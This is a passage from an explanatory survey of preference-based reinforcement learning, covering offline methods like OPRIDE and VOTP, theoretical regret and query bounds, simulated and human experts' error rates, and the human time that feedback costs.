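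After the last answer, OPRIDE labels every recorded step with the average reward predicted by its reward models. With only ten answers, these rewards contain large errors, and a policy trained on them may learn to favor overrated actions. The algorithm therefore lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each batch where the value estimates vary most. If the next state has an estimated value of 10, it adds 7 instead of 9.9 to the estimated value of the action at one of these steps. This makes the policy more cautious as long as values are positive, and Yang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

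OPRIDE's normalised return averaged 61 across the paper's 24 robot-arm tasks, compared with 53 for the best rival method and 33 for OPRL, which selects pairs on which its reward models disagree. Its lead was smaller on six maze tasks, at 57 to 53. On seven of the arm tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the discount adjustment and changed only how they chose questions. The return averaged 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement about reward, and 83 with questions chosen by OPRIDE's rule.

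The recordings account for some of this success. For each arm task, 50 of the 1,000 trajectories came from a scripted policy for that task, with some noise added to its actions. The other 950 came from a version of it that acted at random 80% of the time. To see how much the answers contributed, Yang and colleagues trained policies on the same recordings with every reward set to zero:

| Task | Zero reward, no answers | OPRL, 10 answers | OPRIDE, 10 answers |
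|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Push a coffee mug | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |

The ten answers made a large difference on sweeping and pushing a mug, but almost none on the plain pushing task. OPRL did worse than zero reward on six of the seven tasks, so using a reward model fitted to ten answers can be worse than having no reward model.

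The recordings' exact contribution is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. With every reward at zero, the offline learning algorithm should just imitate the recordings. Yet elsewhere the paper reports a score of only 1.2 on the pushing task for what it labels behavioural cloning.

In a separate test, the pushing score rose from 51 with 10 answers to 77 with 20 and 83 with 30, but only to 84 with 100. The disassembly score levelled off at about 38. Beyond about 30 answers, the recordings or the learning algorithm probably limited the scores, and asking the expert more questions could do little to improve either.

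## How many comparisons are enough in theory?

The point at which OPRIDE stopped improving doesn't show how many answers a different task would need. Theorists try to work this out in advance by assuming a simple form for the expert's preferences, then proving how quickly an algorithm can learn a good policy from her answers.

### A score with a few unknown weights

Most of these proofs add one assumption to the Bradley–Terry model. Each trajectory has a known list of d numbers, its *feature vector* φ, and the expert's score for the trajectory is a weighted sum of those numbers:

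P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ(A) − φ(B))))

Here w is the list of unknown weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose Hopper's features are the height of its jump and how far it turns, with weights 1 and 2. If Hopper jumps one unit higher in A than in B but turns a quarter of a unit less, A's score is higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the expert prefers A with probability 0.62.

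If every feature is a sum over time steps, this is the summed-reward model from earlier sections. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) also allows features of a whole trajectory, such as whether Hopper completed a turn before it landed. Its model can therefore score a landing after a flip differently from a landing after a hop, but the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier.

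### Regret, the final policy and the number of questions

In each round, the agent runs two policies and gets one trajectory from each. The loss for the round is the average amount by which the two policies' expected returns fall short of the best policy's. *Regret* is the sum of these losses over T rounds. *Suboptimality*, or simple regret, is the shortfall of the one policy the agent outputs at the end. The number of queries is counted separately from both.

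An agent that tries bad policies for 1,000 rounds and then outputs an excellent one has high regret but low suboptimality. An agent with a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds loses only 0.01 per round on average, but its last policy may be one of its few bad ones. Neither regret nor suboptimality measures how often the agent queried the expert.

Many of the bounds below grow as √T, so, as with UBP2, halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds. Choosing queries carefully can't always reduce the number needed. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, Sekhari and colleagues showed in 2023 that in the worst case, an algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to T to keep its regret at √T.

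### Why pairs must differ in more than one direction

Suppose the expert compares 100 pairs of trajectories that differ by one unit in height and not at all in rotation. The agent learns how much she values height, but the weight on rotation could still be anything. It can't tell whether a flip is worth a lower jump, and 10,000 more comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. If every pair differs equally in height and rotation, the agent learns only the sum of the two weights.

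The *design matrix* keeps track of which directions the questions have covered. Write x for the difference between the two feature vectors in a question. Then

V = λI + the sum of xxᵀ over all questions so far

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty about the score difference of any new pair x is proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x). With λ = 1, three ways of spending 100 questions give:

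| Questions | Determinant of V | Uncertainty about height | Uncertainty about rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 differ in height only | 101 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 differ equally in both | 201 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 differ in height, 50 in rotation | 2,601 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Choosing the questions that maximise the determinant is called *D-optimal design*. A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that, after n questions chosen this way, the squared uncertainty is at most about d/n for every candidate pair. In our example, d/n is 2/100, and its square root is about 0.14, which matches the last row.

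Unlike information gain, the determinant doesn't depend on the expert's likely answers, so an algorithm can choose a whole batch of questions before she answers any. But it also doesn't account for how obvious each question is. If two trajectories' scores differ by 10, the expert will nearly always choose the higher-scoring one, and her answer would almost certainly be the same if the gap were 9 or 11.

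The bounds allow for this with a constant κ, which is 1 divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at its flattest relevant point. If the largest possible gap in score is z, then κ = 2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ. κ is about 10 for a gap of 2, 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10.

### Sampling two plausible rewards

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe was the first regret guarantee for learning from trajectory preferences. Their features count how often a trajectory takes each action in each state, so a task with S states and A actions has SA weights. The algorithm keeps one posterior over the weights and another over how the world responds to actions. In each round, it does the following:

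1. It draws a reward and a model of the world from the posteriors and computes the best policy for that combination.
2. It does the same again with fresh draws.
3. It runs both policies and asks the expert which trajectory is better.
4. It updates both posteriors.

While the posteriors are wide, the two policies tend to differ, so the agent explores. As the posteriors narrow, both policies approach the best one.

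Both trajectories add to the regret, but the expert's answer depends only on the difference between them. If the agent runs one bad policy twice and gets the same trajectory both times, its regret grows but it learns nothing about the expert's preferences. Proofs for learning from numerical rewards don't cover this case, because they assume that every observation that adds regret is also informative. Novoseller and colleagues instead divided the squared loss in each round by the information gained about the best policy. They showed that this ratio eventually stays below a fixed limit, so the agent can't keep losing return without learning.

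In the long run, regret grows no faster than S√(2AT log A), where T is the number of environment steps. The proof assumes that the probability of a correct answer rises linearly with the gap in score, rather than following the Bradley–Terry curve. It also doesn't show how large T must be before this rate applies.

Even if we ignore that last problem, the bound is loose. With six states, two actions and attempts of 50 steps, the formula limits the total loss over 10,000 rounds to about 10,000. The straight-line model already guarantees that limit, because the two attempts in a round can lose at most 1 between them. The formula therefore gives no tighter limit until the expert has answered about 10,000 questions.

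The algorithm did far better than this in simulation. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on a six-state problem called RiverSwim, on random problems with ten states, and on mountain car, using a program as the expert. It performed nearly as well as an algorithm that received numerical rewards. In RiverSwim, a small reward is easy to find and can keep the agent from seeking a larger one. Most versions of the algorithm did better there when the simulated expert made some mistakes than when it made almost none, because near-perfect answers made it harder for the agent to abandon the small reward.

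### The cost of optimism

Pacchiano and colleagues proved a non-asymptotic bound for the Bradley–Terry curve. Like BRIDGE, their algorithm drops policies that are clearly worse than another and compares the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain.

Suppose the estimated scores are 5.0 for hopping, 4.6 for flipping and 1.0 for falling over, and the uncertainty about each difference is 0.8. Flipping remains a candidate because it trails hopping by only 0.4, while falling over is eliminated because it trails by 4.0. The expert then compares a hop with a flip. The algorithm keeps regret down by never asking the expert about a policy that is clearly bad.

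If the algorithm knows how the world responds to actions, regret grows roughly as d√T, which is close to the best possible dependence on d and T. If it doesn't, there are extra terms that grow with the number of states and actions. (The paper's abstract and its main theorem give different formulas for them.)

The difficulty is finding the most uncertain pair of policies. Ordinary planning is manageable because return adds up over time steps, so a computer can solve the last step first and work backwards. The uncertainty about a pair of policies doesn't add up like this. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that finding the pair that maximizes it is intractable even in small worlds whose dynamics the algorithm knows. With six states, two actions and 50 steps, there are 2^300 (about 10^90) policies that choose one action for each state and time step, and more if policies can remember the past.

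### Exploring with random weights

In 2023, Wu and Sun replaced this search with random noise. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, credit them with the first efficient algorithm for preferences in worlds whose dynamics are linear in known features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extended the approach to other worlds by leaving the planning to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round has five steps:

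1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw random weights from a bell curve around the fitted ones. The curve is widest in the directions that V covers least.
3. Use the reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for the random weights.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy, and ask the expert which trajectory is better.
5. Add the difference in features to V.

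If the comparisons have covered height but not rotation, the random weight on rotation will vary widely from round to round. When it is large, the planner will look for a flip. The proof depends on the draws being optimistic often enough. In at least roughly 9% of rounds, the random weights make the best available improvement on the previous policy look at least as large as it is. This is enough to bound regret without searching all the policies, but the bound is larger by a factor of about √d.

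Leaving out logarithms, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare the regret bounds as follows:

| Algorithm | Regret grows as | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | κd√T | not in general |
| Wu and Sun | d³√(κT) | yes, with linear dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | √(κd³T) | yes, with a good enough planner |

With ten features, d³ is 1,000 and √(d³) is about 32. Because the average loss shrinks only as 1/√T, the smaller factor gives the same guarantee with a thousandth as many rounds.

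A second version of the algorithm is designed only to produce a good final policy. It centres the random weights on zero, so it explores without regard to performance, and at the end it plans with the average of all its fitted weights. Its regret may grow in proportion to T, but it finds a policy within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² rounds.

Suppose there are ten features, scores can differ by up to 5, and we want a policy within 0.5 of the best. The formula gives 150 × 1,000 / 0.25, or 600,000 questions, before constants and logarithms. The number is much larger for long trajectories. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ = 0.99, two returns can differ by up to 200, and κ has 87 digits. The formula uses the widest possible gap, even if the agent never shows the expert two trajectories that far apart.

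### Asking in batches

Asking after every round also keeps the expert waiting for the planner. In a further version, the agent collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them until they would raise the determinant of V by a set factor. A greedy search then repeatedly picks the pair that raises the determinant most, until the determinant is as large as it would be if the expert compared every collected pair once. The expert can answer the whole batch in one sitting, or several experts can share it.

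The regret bound rises by only a constant factor, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically with T. The proof doesn't guarantee fewer questions, because of the worst case that Sekhari and colleagues found. The search may also select the same pair several times, and repeating a pair helps only if the answers are independent.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the three regret-minimising variants on a simulated cart-pole, with a program as the expert. One variant queried the expert after every round, one in batches, and one in batches chosen by the determinant. Training lasted 30 rounds with five pairs of trajectories in each, so each variant could use at most 150 comparisons. All three came close to the performance of a policy trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, on about 4.9 million values of the true reward. The variant that used the determinant scored highest and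 used considerably fewer comparisons than the others. The exploring version performed badly during training but produced a good final policy, as the theory predicts.

Cart-pole is an easy task, and the researchers set the amount of random noise with a simple formula of their own instead of the one in the proof. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work with very few answers, but not that the bound explains why.

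### When preference learning reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning

Step 3 of the algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind LOPE) had shown in 2023 that the problem can in general be reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning, with a bound of about κ²d³/ε² queries. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues lowered the κ² factor to κ.

Suppose the fitted weights give the difference in value between any two policies to within 0.1. If the planner finds the best policy for those weights, the truly best policy can beat it by at most 0.1. Learning from preferences therefore requires experience and enough expert answers to make the weights accurate, but existing algorithms can do the planning.

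The version by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues requires that:

- the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and both the features and the weights have known maximum sizes
- the expert follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly
- the planner can take any weights and return, with high probability and in reasonable time, a policy within a chosen distance of the best.

Planners of this kind have been proven to work in environments with a modest number of states and in those with linear dynamics. The query bound doesn't include the amount of experience the planner uses, which may be large because the planner runs again in every round.

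### Starting from somebody's biased answers

Often the agent already has a set of stored comparisons, possibly from an unreliable rater. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to add online questions to such a set when only the final policy matters, a problem called *best-policy identification*.

They describe the rater with two numbers, β and λ. The first sets how consistently she follows her own idea of the reward, and the second sets how close that idea is to the truth. Her weights come from a bell curve centered on the true weights, with standard deviation 1/λ, so they are typically off by about 1 when λ = 1 and by about 0.02 when λ = 50.

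Their algorithm, PSPL, first updates its beliefs with the stored answers. It then continues much like dueling posterior sampling, with two draws and one question per round, and delivers the best policy for the most probable reward and dynamics. For K online questions and attempts of H steps, its final shortfall is at most about

√(δ S²AH³ / K)

where δ is a bound on the chance that the stored answers alone would lead to a poor policy. With six states, two actions and 20 steps, the return can be at most 20. If the stored answers are useless (δ = 1), getting within 2 of the best return takes about 144,000 questions, again without constants. If δ is 0.01, it takes about 1,440. (BRIDGE has a similar kind of guarantee, with demonstrations in place of stored answers.)

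In the paper's formula, δ shrinks exponentially as the stored set grows. That seems too optimistic for a biased rater. If she wrongly thinks that rolling on the floor is better than flipping, a million of her answers will lead the agent to the same mistake, and her online answers won't correct it. The printed formula for her error rate also gives a *lower* rate to a rater who knows less, which is the reverse of how Agnihotri and colleagues describe it, so it probably contains a sign error.

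The experiments approximated PSPL because the exact posterior is hard to compute. The program keeps each online answer with probability 0.75 and each stored one with probability 0.6, adds noise to the prior, and refits. Doing this twice gives the two draws. With 1,000 stored comparisons, PSPL had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling and the optimistic algorithm on RiverSwim and mountain car. However, the optimistic algorithm had no access to the stored comparisons, and the proof covers only the exact version of PSPL.

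### Without a list of features

Pavlovic and colleagues replace the feature list with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The reward and the dynamics can then be almost any functions that vary smoothly enough. Their algorithm, PROSTO, also explores by adding noise to the estimated reward, but the noise is a random smooth function instead of a random list of weights. It uses one expert comparison per episode, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of episodes. UBP2's bound also used smooth functions, but it assumed an accurate reward model, whereas PROSTO's proof derives one from the comparisons.

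The guarantee is weak in practice. After K questions, regret grows as K raised to the power

1 − (b − 1)² / (2b(b + 1)), with b = 1 + 2ν/m

where ν measures smoothness and m is the number of dimensions of the state and action together. For ν = 2.5 and four dimensions, the power is 0.89. The average loss does shrink, but halving it takes about 650 times as many questions, compared with four times as many for a √T bound. With ten dimensions, it takes about a billion times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could improve on this rate. The partitioning methods that achieve the best rates with numerical rewards split the space into small regions, which doesn't work when each answer covers a whole trajectory.

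### What deep learning changes

PEBBLE and similar methods violate all three conditions of the reduction. Their features aren't known in advance, because the reward network learns them along with the weights. We could compute a design matrix from the network's last layer, but the next round of training would change what each entry means. Two clips that differed only in a well-covered direction might then differ in a new direction.

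People don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, either. Suppose the expert cares about soft landings, but no feature measures them. If higher jumps tend to end in harder landings, the fitted weights will penalise height. As she answers more questions, the confidence region will shrink around these wrong weights, because it shrinks whether or not the model is right. The same could happen if she judges trajectories by regret, as Knox and colleagues' participants seemed to, but the algorithm models her answers using summed rewards.

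The planner is also unreliable. The proof by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues requires each policy to be within 1/√T of the best for its weights, where T is the number of rounds. That is 0.1 for 100 rounds and 0.01 for 10,000. PPO and soft actor-critic don't guarantee this on a walking robot. If the weights already favour a backflip but the planner can't find one, the expert could answer thousands more questions without improving the policy.

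## How good are the policies when real people answer?

The proofs assume that the expert's mistakes follow a known formula, but real people press the wrong key, forget how a clip began and change their minds about what they want. Researchers test how much this matters by programming mistakes into a simulated expert or by having people answer the queries.

### Simulated experts with human failings

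For the B-Pref tests of 2021, Lee and colleagues wrote six simulated experts. All of them know the task's true reward, and five depart from perfect answers in one way each:

| Expert | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the larger summed reward |
| Stochastic | follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer to a random 10% of queries |
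| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Equal | calls a tie when the two sums are close |
| Skip | declines to compare two poor clips |

The stochastic expert errs more often when the two clips have similar summed rewards. It picks the worse clip 38% of the time if the sums differ by 0.5, but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5. The mistake-prone expert picks the worse clip 10% of the time in both cases, so it will sometimes prefer a fall to a clean run.

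The myopic expert multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight. A person who mainly remembers how a clip ended might weight the steps similarly.

The Equal and Skip experts use a threshold of one tenth of the reward the current policy earns, on average, over a clip of the same length, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If an average clip earns 25, the Equal expert calls a tie when the rewards of two clips are within 2.5 of each other, and the Skip expert skips a pair when neither clip reaches 2.5.

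Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and their rebuilt version of the 2017 method ten times with each expert, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They scored the walking policies relative to policies trained on the true reward, and the arm policies by how often the robot succeeded. They averaged the middle half of the ten results so that unusually good or bad runs would not distort the score.

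Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip experts but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake-prone ones. On Quadruped, the harder walking task, ties and skipped pairs worked better than the Oracle's perfect answers, perhaps because an expert who must always name a winner trains the reward model to score clips differently even when they are worth nearly the same.

Lee and colleagues also tried a standard remedy called label smoothing, which treats each answer as 95% certain. Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance for random answers in 2017. Label smoothing barely helped on Walker with 500 answers from the mistake-prone expert.

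Each of these experts has only one flaw, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they may not closely resemble any real person. The stochastic expert's error rate also depends on the size of the task's rewards. If we multiplied every reward by ten, the same expert would make far fewer mistakes.

### How often do people get it wrong?

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning made errors when comparing clips of Hopper. The participants used the rule that Christiano and colleagues had set for Walker, judging first by distance to the right and then by height to break ties. Their preferences contradicted the true reward 12.8% of the time when they compared two clips at a time, and 10.8% of the time with a second tool that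 let them compare groups of clips.

Knowledgeable people following a simple rule therefore erred about as often as B-Pref's mistake-prone expert, though some of the errors may be cases where the rule and the reward function disagreed. Small differences in error rate around this level can matter a great deal. Cao and colleagues tested their residual reward models, which add a learned correction to a rough reward, on a button-pressing task with simulated mistakes. The table gives the final success rate in per cent.

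| Reward | Stochastic expert | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from answers alone | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written rough reward plus correction | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5's rough reward plus correction | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Reward from demonstrations plus correction | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |
| True reward | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first column comes from PEBBLE after 300,000 steps and the other two from Meta-Reward-Net after 500,000, so only the last two are comparable. With the hand-written rough reward, raising the error rate from 10% to 15% cut success by more than half. The rough reward probably helps because wrong answers can't change it. However, this is a single task, and someone had to supply a useful rough reward first. (*RIME* and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* try to limit the damage from wrong answers without one.)

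People's errors may do less harm than you would expect from these figures. A person is more likely to confuse two similar hops than to prefer a fall to a hop, and confusing similar hops does the policy little harm. Kompatscher and colleagues don't report which pairs their participants got wrong, but Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained reward model still worked when people were wrong up to a quarter of the time.

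A person's standards can also change during training, which none of the B-Pref experts simulates. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied recordings of 50 people rating game-playing agents as they learned. They found that the same person often gave very different ratings at different times to behaviour that looked nearly identical. They suspect that people reward an agent for trying at first and expect results later.

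Another possible explanation is that people judged consistently, but by a standard that depends on what happened earlier. Each rated trajectory contained only three camera images and the agent's actions. An agent searching for treasure is making progress when it first enters a corridor and wasting time when it enters for the third time, but the images may look the same.

### More answers from the same minutes

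Kompatscher and colleagues designed their second tool to make better use of a person's time. It arranges all the clips in a ring-shaped tree, with similar movements on the same branch. The user clicks two branches, watches their clips side by side and picks the better group. Before picking, she can remove clips that don't belong. She can also ignore the tool's suggestions and choose her own groups.

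If an expert prefers a group of six clips to a group of four, that implies 24 preferences between single clips, but the program samples only six of them, the number of clips in the larger group. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the pairs, the policies often got stuck in poor behavior.

Each of the ten participants used each tool for 21 minutes, in seven rounds of three minutes. After every round, the program retrained for about two minutes and produced new clips. The group tool led to slightly fewer wrong preferences and, on average, to better policies:

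| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the policy | 648 | 1,043 |
| Participants whose policy was better with this tool | 3 | 7 |

On average, the group tool also yielded 86.7% more preferences in the same time. But Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would have about a one in six chance of winning at least seven times out of ten. Both tools suggested comparisons on which the reward models disagreed, so the study has no baseline with random queries. Participants rated the group tool as more useful and more efficient, but harder to use.

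The extra preferences are also worth less than separate answers, because several come from one judgement. A simulation by the same researchers supports this. When they limited each method to the same number of preferences, comparing groups the algorithm selected led to worse policies than comparing single pairs.

When there was no limit on preferences, a simulated user that explored the clips and chose its own groups produced policies that scored 69% higher on average than those from pairwise comparison. But this program chose groups by looking up their true returns, and it spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A person can only estimate returns from the videos, so the 21-minute sessions are a more realistic test, though less conclusive.

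Ji and Chen instead derive comparisons from ratings. They used recordings from GUIDE, an earlier system in which a person watches an agent learn and continuously rates it between −1 and 1. They take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and assume that the person's standards stay the same during that time. They then compare all 45 pairs of ratings in this window. A difference of less than 5% of the full range counts as a tie, so ratings of 0.30 and 0.36 are a tie, while 0.30 and 0.70 give a preference.

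At this rate, ten minutes of feedback contains about 1,200 ratings. Moving the window forward one rating at a time produces about 10,800 different pairs, although nobody compared any clips.

The agents played bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People rated each agent for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other two games. During this time, the agent also received occasional rewards from the game. It then trained for another 15 or 50 minutes with a reward model based on the ratings. The baseline is GUIDE's own reward model, which is trained to predict each rating directly.

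For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, converting ratings into comparisons produced better policies than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Short windows can correct for drifting standards, but they help little when someone's ratings are careless from one second to the next.

Ji and Chen therefore added a vote in which the 50 people's reward models each compared every pair of clips, and they trained a new reward model on the share of votes for each clip. The new model produced the best policies in all three games. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, these policies also beat policies trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

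However, the voting method used feedback from 50 people, while the individual method used feedback from one. It is fairer to compare voting with a single reward model trained on everybody's pairs, which uses the same feedback. That model did better than voting in bowling and worse in the other two games, so voting seems to help when people's ratings conflict. Nobody in the study compared clips directly, so the results can't show whether converted ratings are as good as real comparisons.

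### People's answers and a program's

Human answers can also work where a program's answers have failed. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case from tests of its method, VOTP, which learns from stored recordings and needs only about ten answers. A video model, which other researchers trained on clips of everyday human activities, converts each clip into a list of numbers. VOTP then uses the clips the expert has judged to guess her preferences between thousands of others.

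It does this with *optimal transport*, which finds the best way to match one collection of things to another. Here the best matching is the one with the smallest total distance between the matched clips' lists of numbers. Every judged clip must receive the same total share of the matching, and so must every unjudged clip.

Suppose the expert has preferred clip G to clip B, and the algorithm has to label the unjudged clips X and Y. The matching might come out like this:

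| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| G (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B (rejected) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X mostly resembles G, and Y mostly resembles B. The algorithm multiplies the shares for this pairing, 0.4 × 0.4, and subtracts the product of the shares for the opposite pairing (X with B and Y with G), 0.1 × 0.1. After rescaling, the score for X over Y is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. When there are more judged pairs, the algorithm adds up the evidence from all of them. It keeps only the labels with high enough scores and trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on them and the expert's own answers.

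Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on eight sets of recordings from simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. On seven of them, a program gave the ten answers. The resulting policies averaged 78.6, compared with 49.7 for a reward model fitted to the ten answers alone and 81.6 for policies trained on the true reward. (These averages mix success rates on the arm tasks with normalised scores on the walking tasks.)

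For the eighth set, which recorded Hopper while it was still learning, Luu and colleagues used human answers instead of a program's. The program's answers had been ineffective with the rival methods, even in large numbers. With ten human answers, VOTP scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 of a policy trained on the true reward. Luu and colleagues don't explain why the program's answers failed. Perhaps Hopper earns a high reward by lunging forward just before it falls, while a person can see the fall coming. That would fit Knox and colleagues' evidence that people judge how good a position the agent ends up in, as well as the reward so far.

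In other studies, it is harder to separate the person's contribution from the program's. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to teach a simulated arm to open a window, with a budget of 400 queries over the first 200,000 steps. The volunteers saw two clips side by side, each with its total true reward displayed above it, and chose one with the arrow keys. Cao and colleagues describe this number as a soft reference, but a volunteer who always chose the clip with the higher number would give the same answers as a perfect simulated expert.

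The arm learned faster and succeeded more often with a residual reward model than with PEBBLE. The residual model started from a rough reward, the distance from the hand to the window handle, so the volunteers only had to teach the rest. This advantage may have little to do with human mistakes, because PEBBLE also did worse in a separate test with a program as the expert. With only five answers per round, or about 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while residual models with a hand-written or GPT-5 rough reward stayed at 85% or more. Cao and colleagues asked the volunteers to avoid ties, although ties had helped on Quadruped.

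### From human answers to a physical robot

Cao and colleagues tested policies on a physical Franka Panda arm, but a program rather than people had answered the comparisons used to train them. After 800,000 steps of simulated training, the arm pushed a block to its target in 95% of attempts with a residual reward model and 90% with PEBBLE. In a harder task, where the arm had to pick up the block first, it succeeded in 95% of attempts with the residual reward model and 0% with PEBBLE.

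Luu and colleagues trained a physical Sawyer robot arm on human answers. They first steered the arm by keyboard to record 50 attempts at each of two tasks, lifting a banana and opening a drawer. Half of the attempts succeeded. A person then compared five pairs of clips for the banana task and ten for the drawer task. VOTP used these answers to label thousands of other pairs, and an offline algorithm computed a policy from the recordings. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

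| Method | Lift banana | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings | 2 | 4 |
| Reward model from human answers alone | 5 | 5 |
| VOTP | 8 | 7 |

Ten attempts are too few to establish that VOTP is better than the plain reward model. Even with both tasks combined, 15 successes against 10 could easily be due to chance. However, the plain reward model wrongly gave high rewards to the second half of one failed attempt at the banana task, while VOTP's rewards stayed clearly below those for a successful attempt.

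Most of the information came from the recordings rather than the person's answers. The recordings already contained 25 successful attempts per task, and the answers helped the algorithm tell these from the failures. The e-puck that learned from five answers in 2013 also got most of its information from something other than the answers.

### When the expert also gives a reason

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not whether the other one was dangerous. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues therefore also ask people to give a reason for their preference. Their agent drives a car around a simulated racetrack, seen from above. In the harder version, it also has to avoid potholes and other cars.

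Their method keeps the agent from practising its mistakes in the environment where it will eventually drive:

1. A neural network learns from old recordings how the world responds to the car's controls. It can then act as a simulator.
2. A person drives inside this learned simulator for a few minutes, and deliberately leaves the track or hits things now and then.
3. A person compares pairs of clips from these drives and gives a reason for each choice. The reward model learns from both.
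4. In the real game, the agent simulates many possible sequences of actions, carries out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, then plans again.

In the simplest version, the person says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are safe. The algorithm might record a safe clip as preferred to an unsafe one with probability 1, and the faster of two safe clips as preferred with probability 0.75.

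Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 fits best when the two clips' summed rewards differ by 1.1. No finite difference fits a label of 1 perfectly, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. The agent is then less likely to cut across the grass to save time. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove a related result: while the reward model gives both clips similar rewards, safety labels affect its training more than other labels do, twice as much with labels of 1 and 0.75. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy will be safe, since the learned simulator may be wrong and the reward model may be inaccurate in new situations.

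This version also treats two unsafe clips as a tie. A car that touches the grass with one wheel and a car that drives into a field get the same label, so the agent doesn't learn which is worse. In the version with several reasons, the person names the most serious problem and can still prefer one of the two clips.

In Kazantzidis and colleagues' experiments with real users, preferences led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback within the learned simulator. Adding reasons could make the driving considerably safer, or reduce the particular dangers the user cared about most, but it sometimes made the driving slower or less safe in another way. Having a person drive in the simulator took much less computing time during training than generating the clips automatically.

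A program couldn't have replaced the people here, because the game's reward function applies to the real game and can't score clips that exist only in the learned simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues still use the reward function to score the policy at the end. They separately measure how often the car leaves the track, hits a pothole or crashes into another car.

### Who judges the finished behaviour?

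Most of these studies score the final policy with a reward function or success rate that the researchers had from the start. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it limits what we can learn from the human answers. Kompatscher and colleagues' participants, like the 2017 contractors, were applying a rule the researchers had given them.

Tasks without a true reward come closer to testing whether people can convey a goal that nobody has put into words. Kompatscher and colleagues used their group tool to teach Cheetah to stand up, Walker to do the splits, and Hopper to do a double backflip. They show the results as videos, as the 2017 team did with its single backflip. The people who taught each movement also judged it a success, and the study included no runs with the pairwise tool for comparison.

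A stronger test would have other people compare videos of the finished policies without knowing which method produced each one. It would also need several trainers per task, because people may disagree about whether a backflip is elegant or clumsy.

### What the answers cost in human time

The table compares how much human time went into several policies. The times in the last two rows are estimates based on the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took per answer.

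| Study | Who gave the feedback | Feedback for one policy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari game | contractors | 5,500 comparisons | about 5 hours |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | authors | 900 comparisons | under 1 hour |
| Kompatscher and colleagues, double backflip | authors | 1,032 preferences, from groups | 34 minutes |
| Kompatscher and colleagues, hopping | one practitioner | varied | 21 minutes |
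| Ji and Chen, treasure hunt | one evaluator | about 1,200 ratings | 10 minutes |
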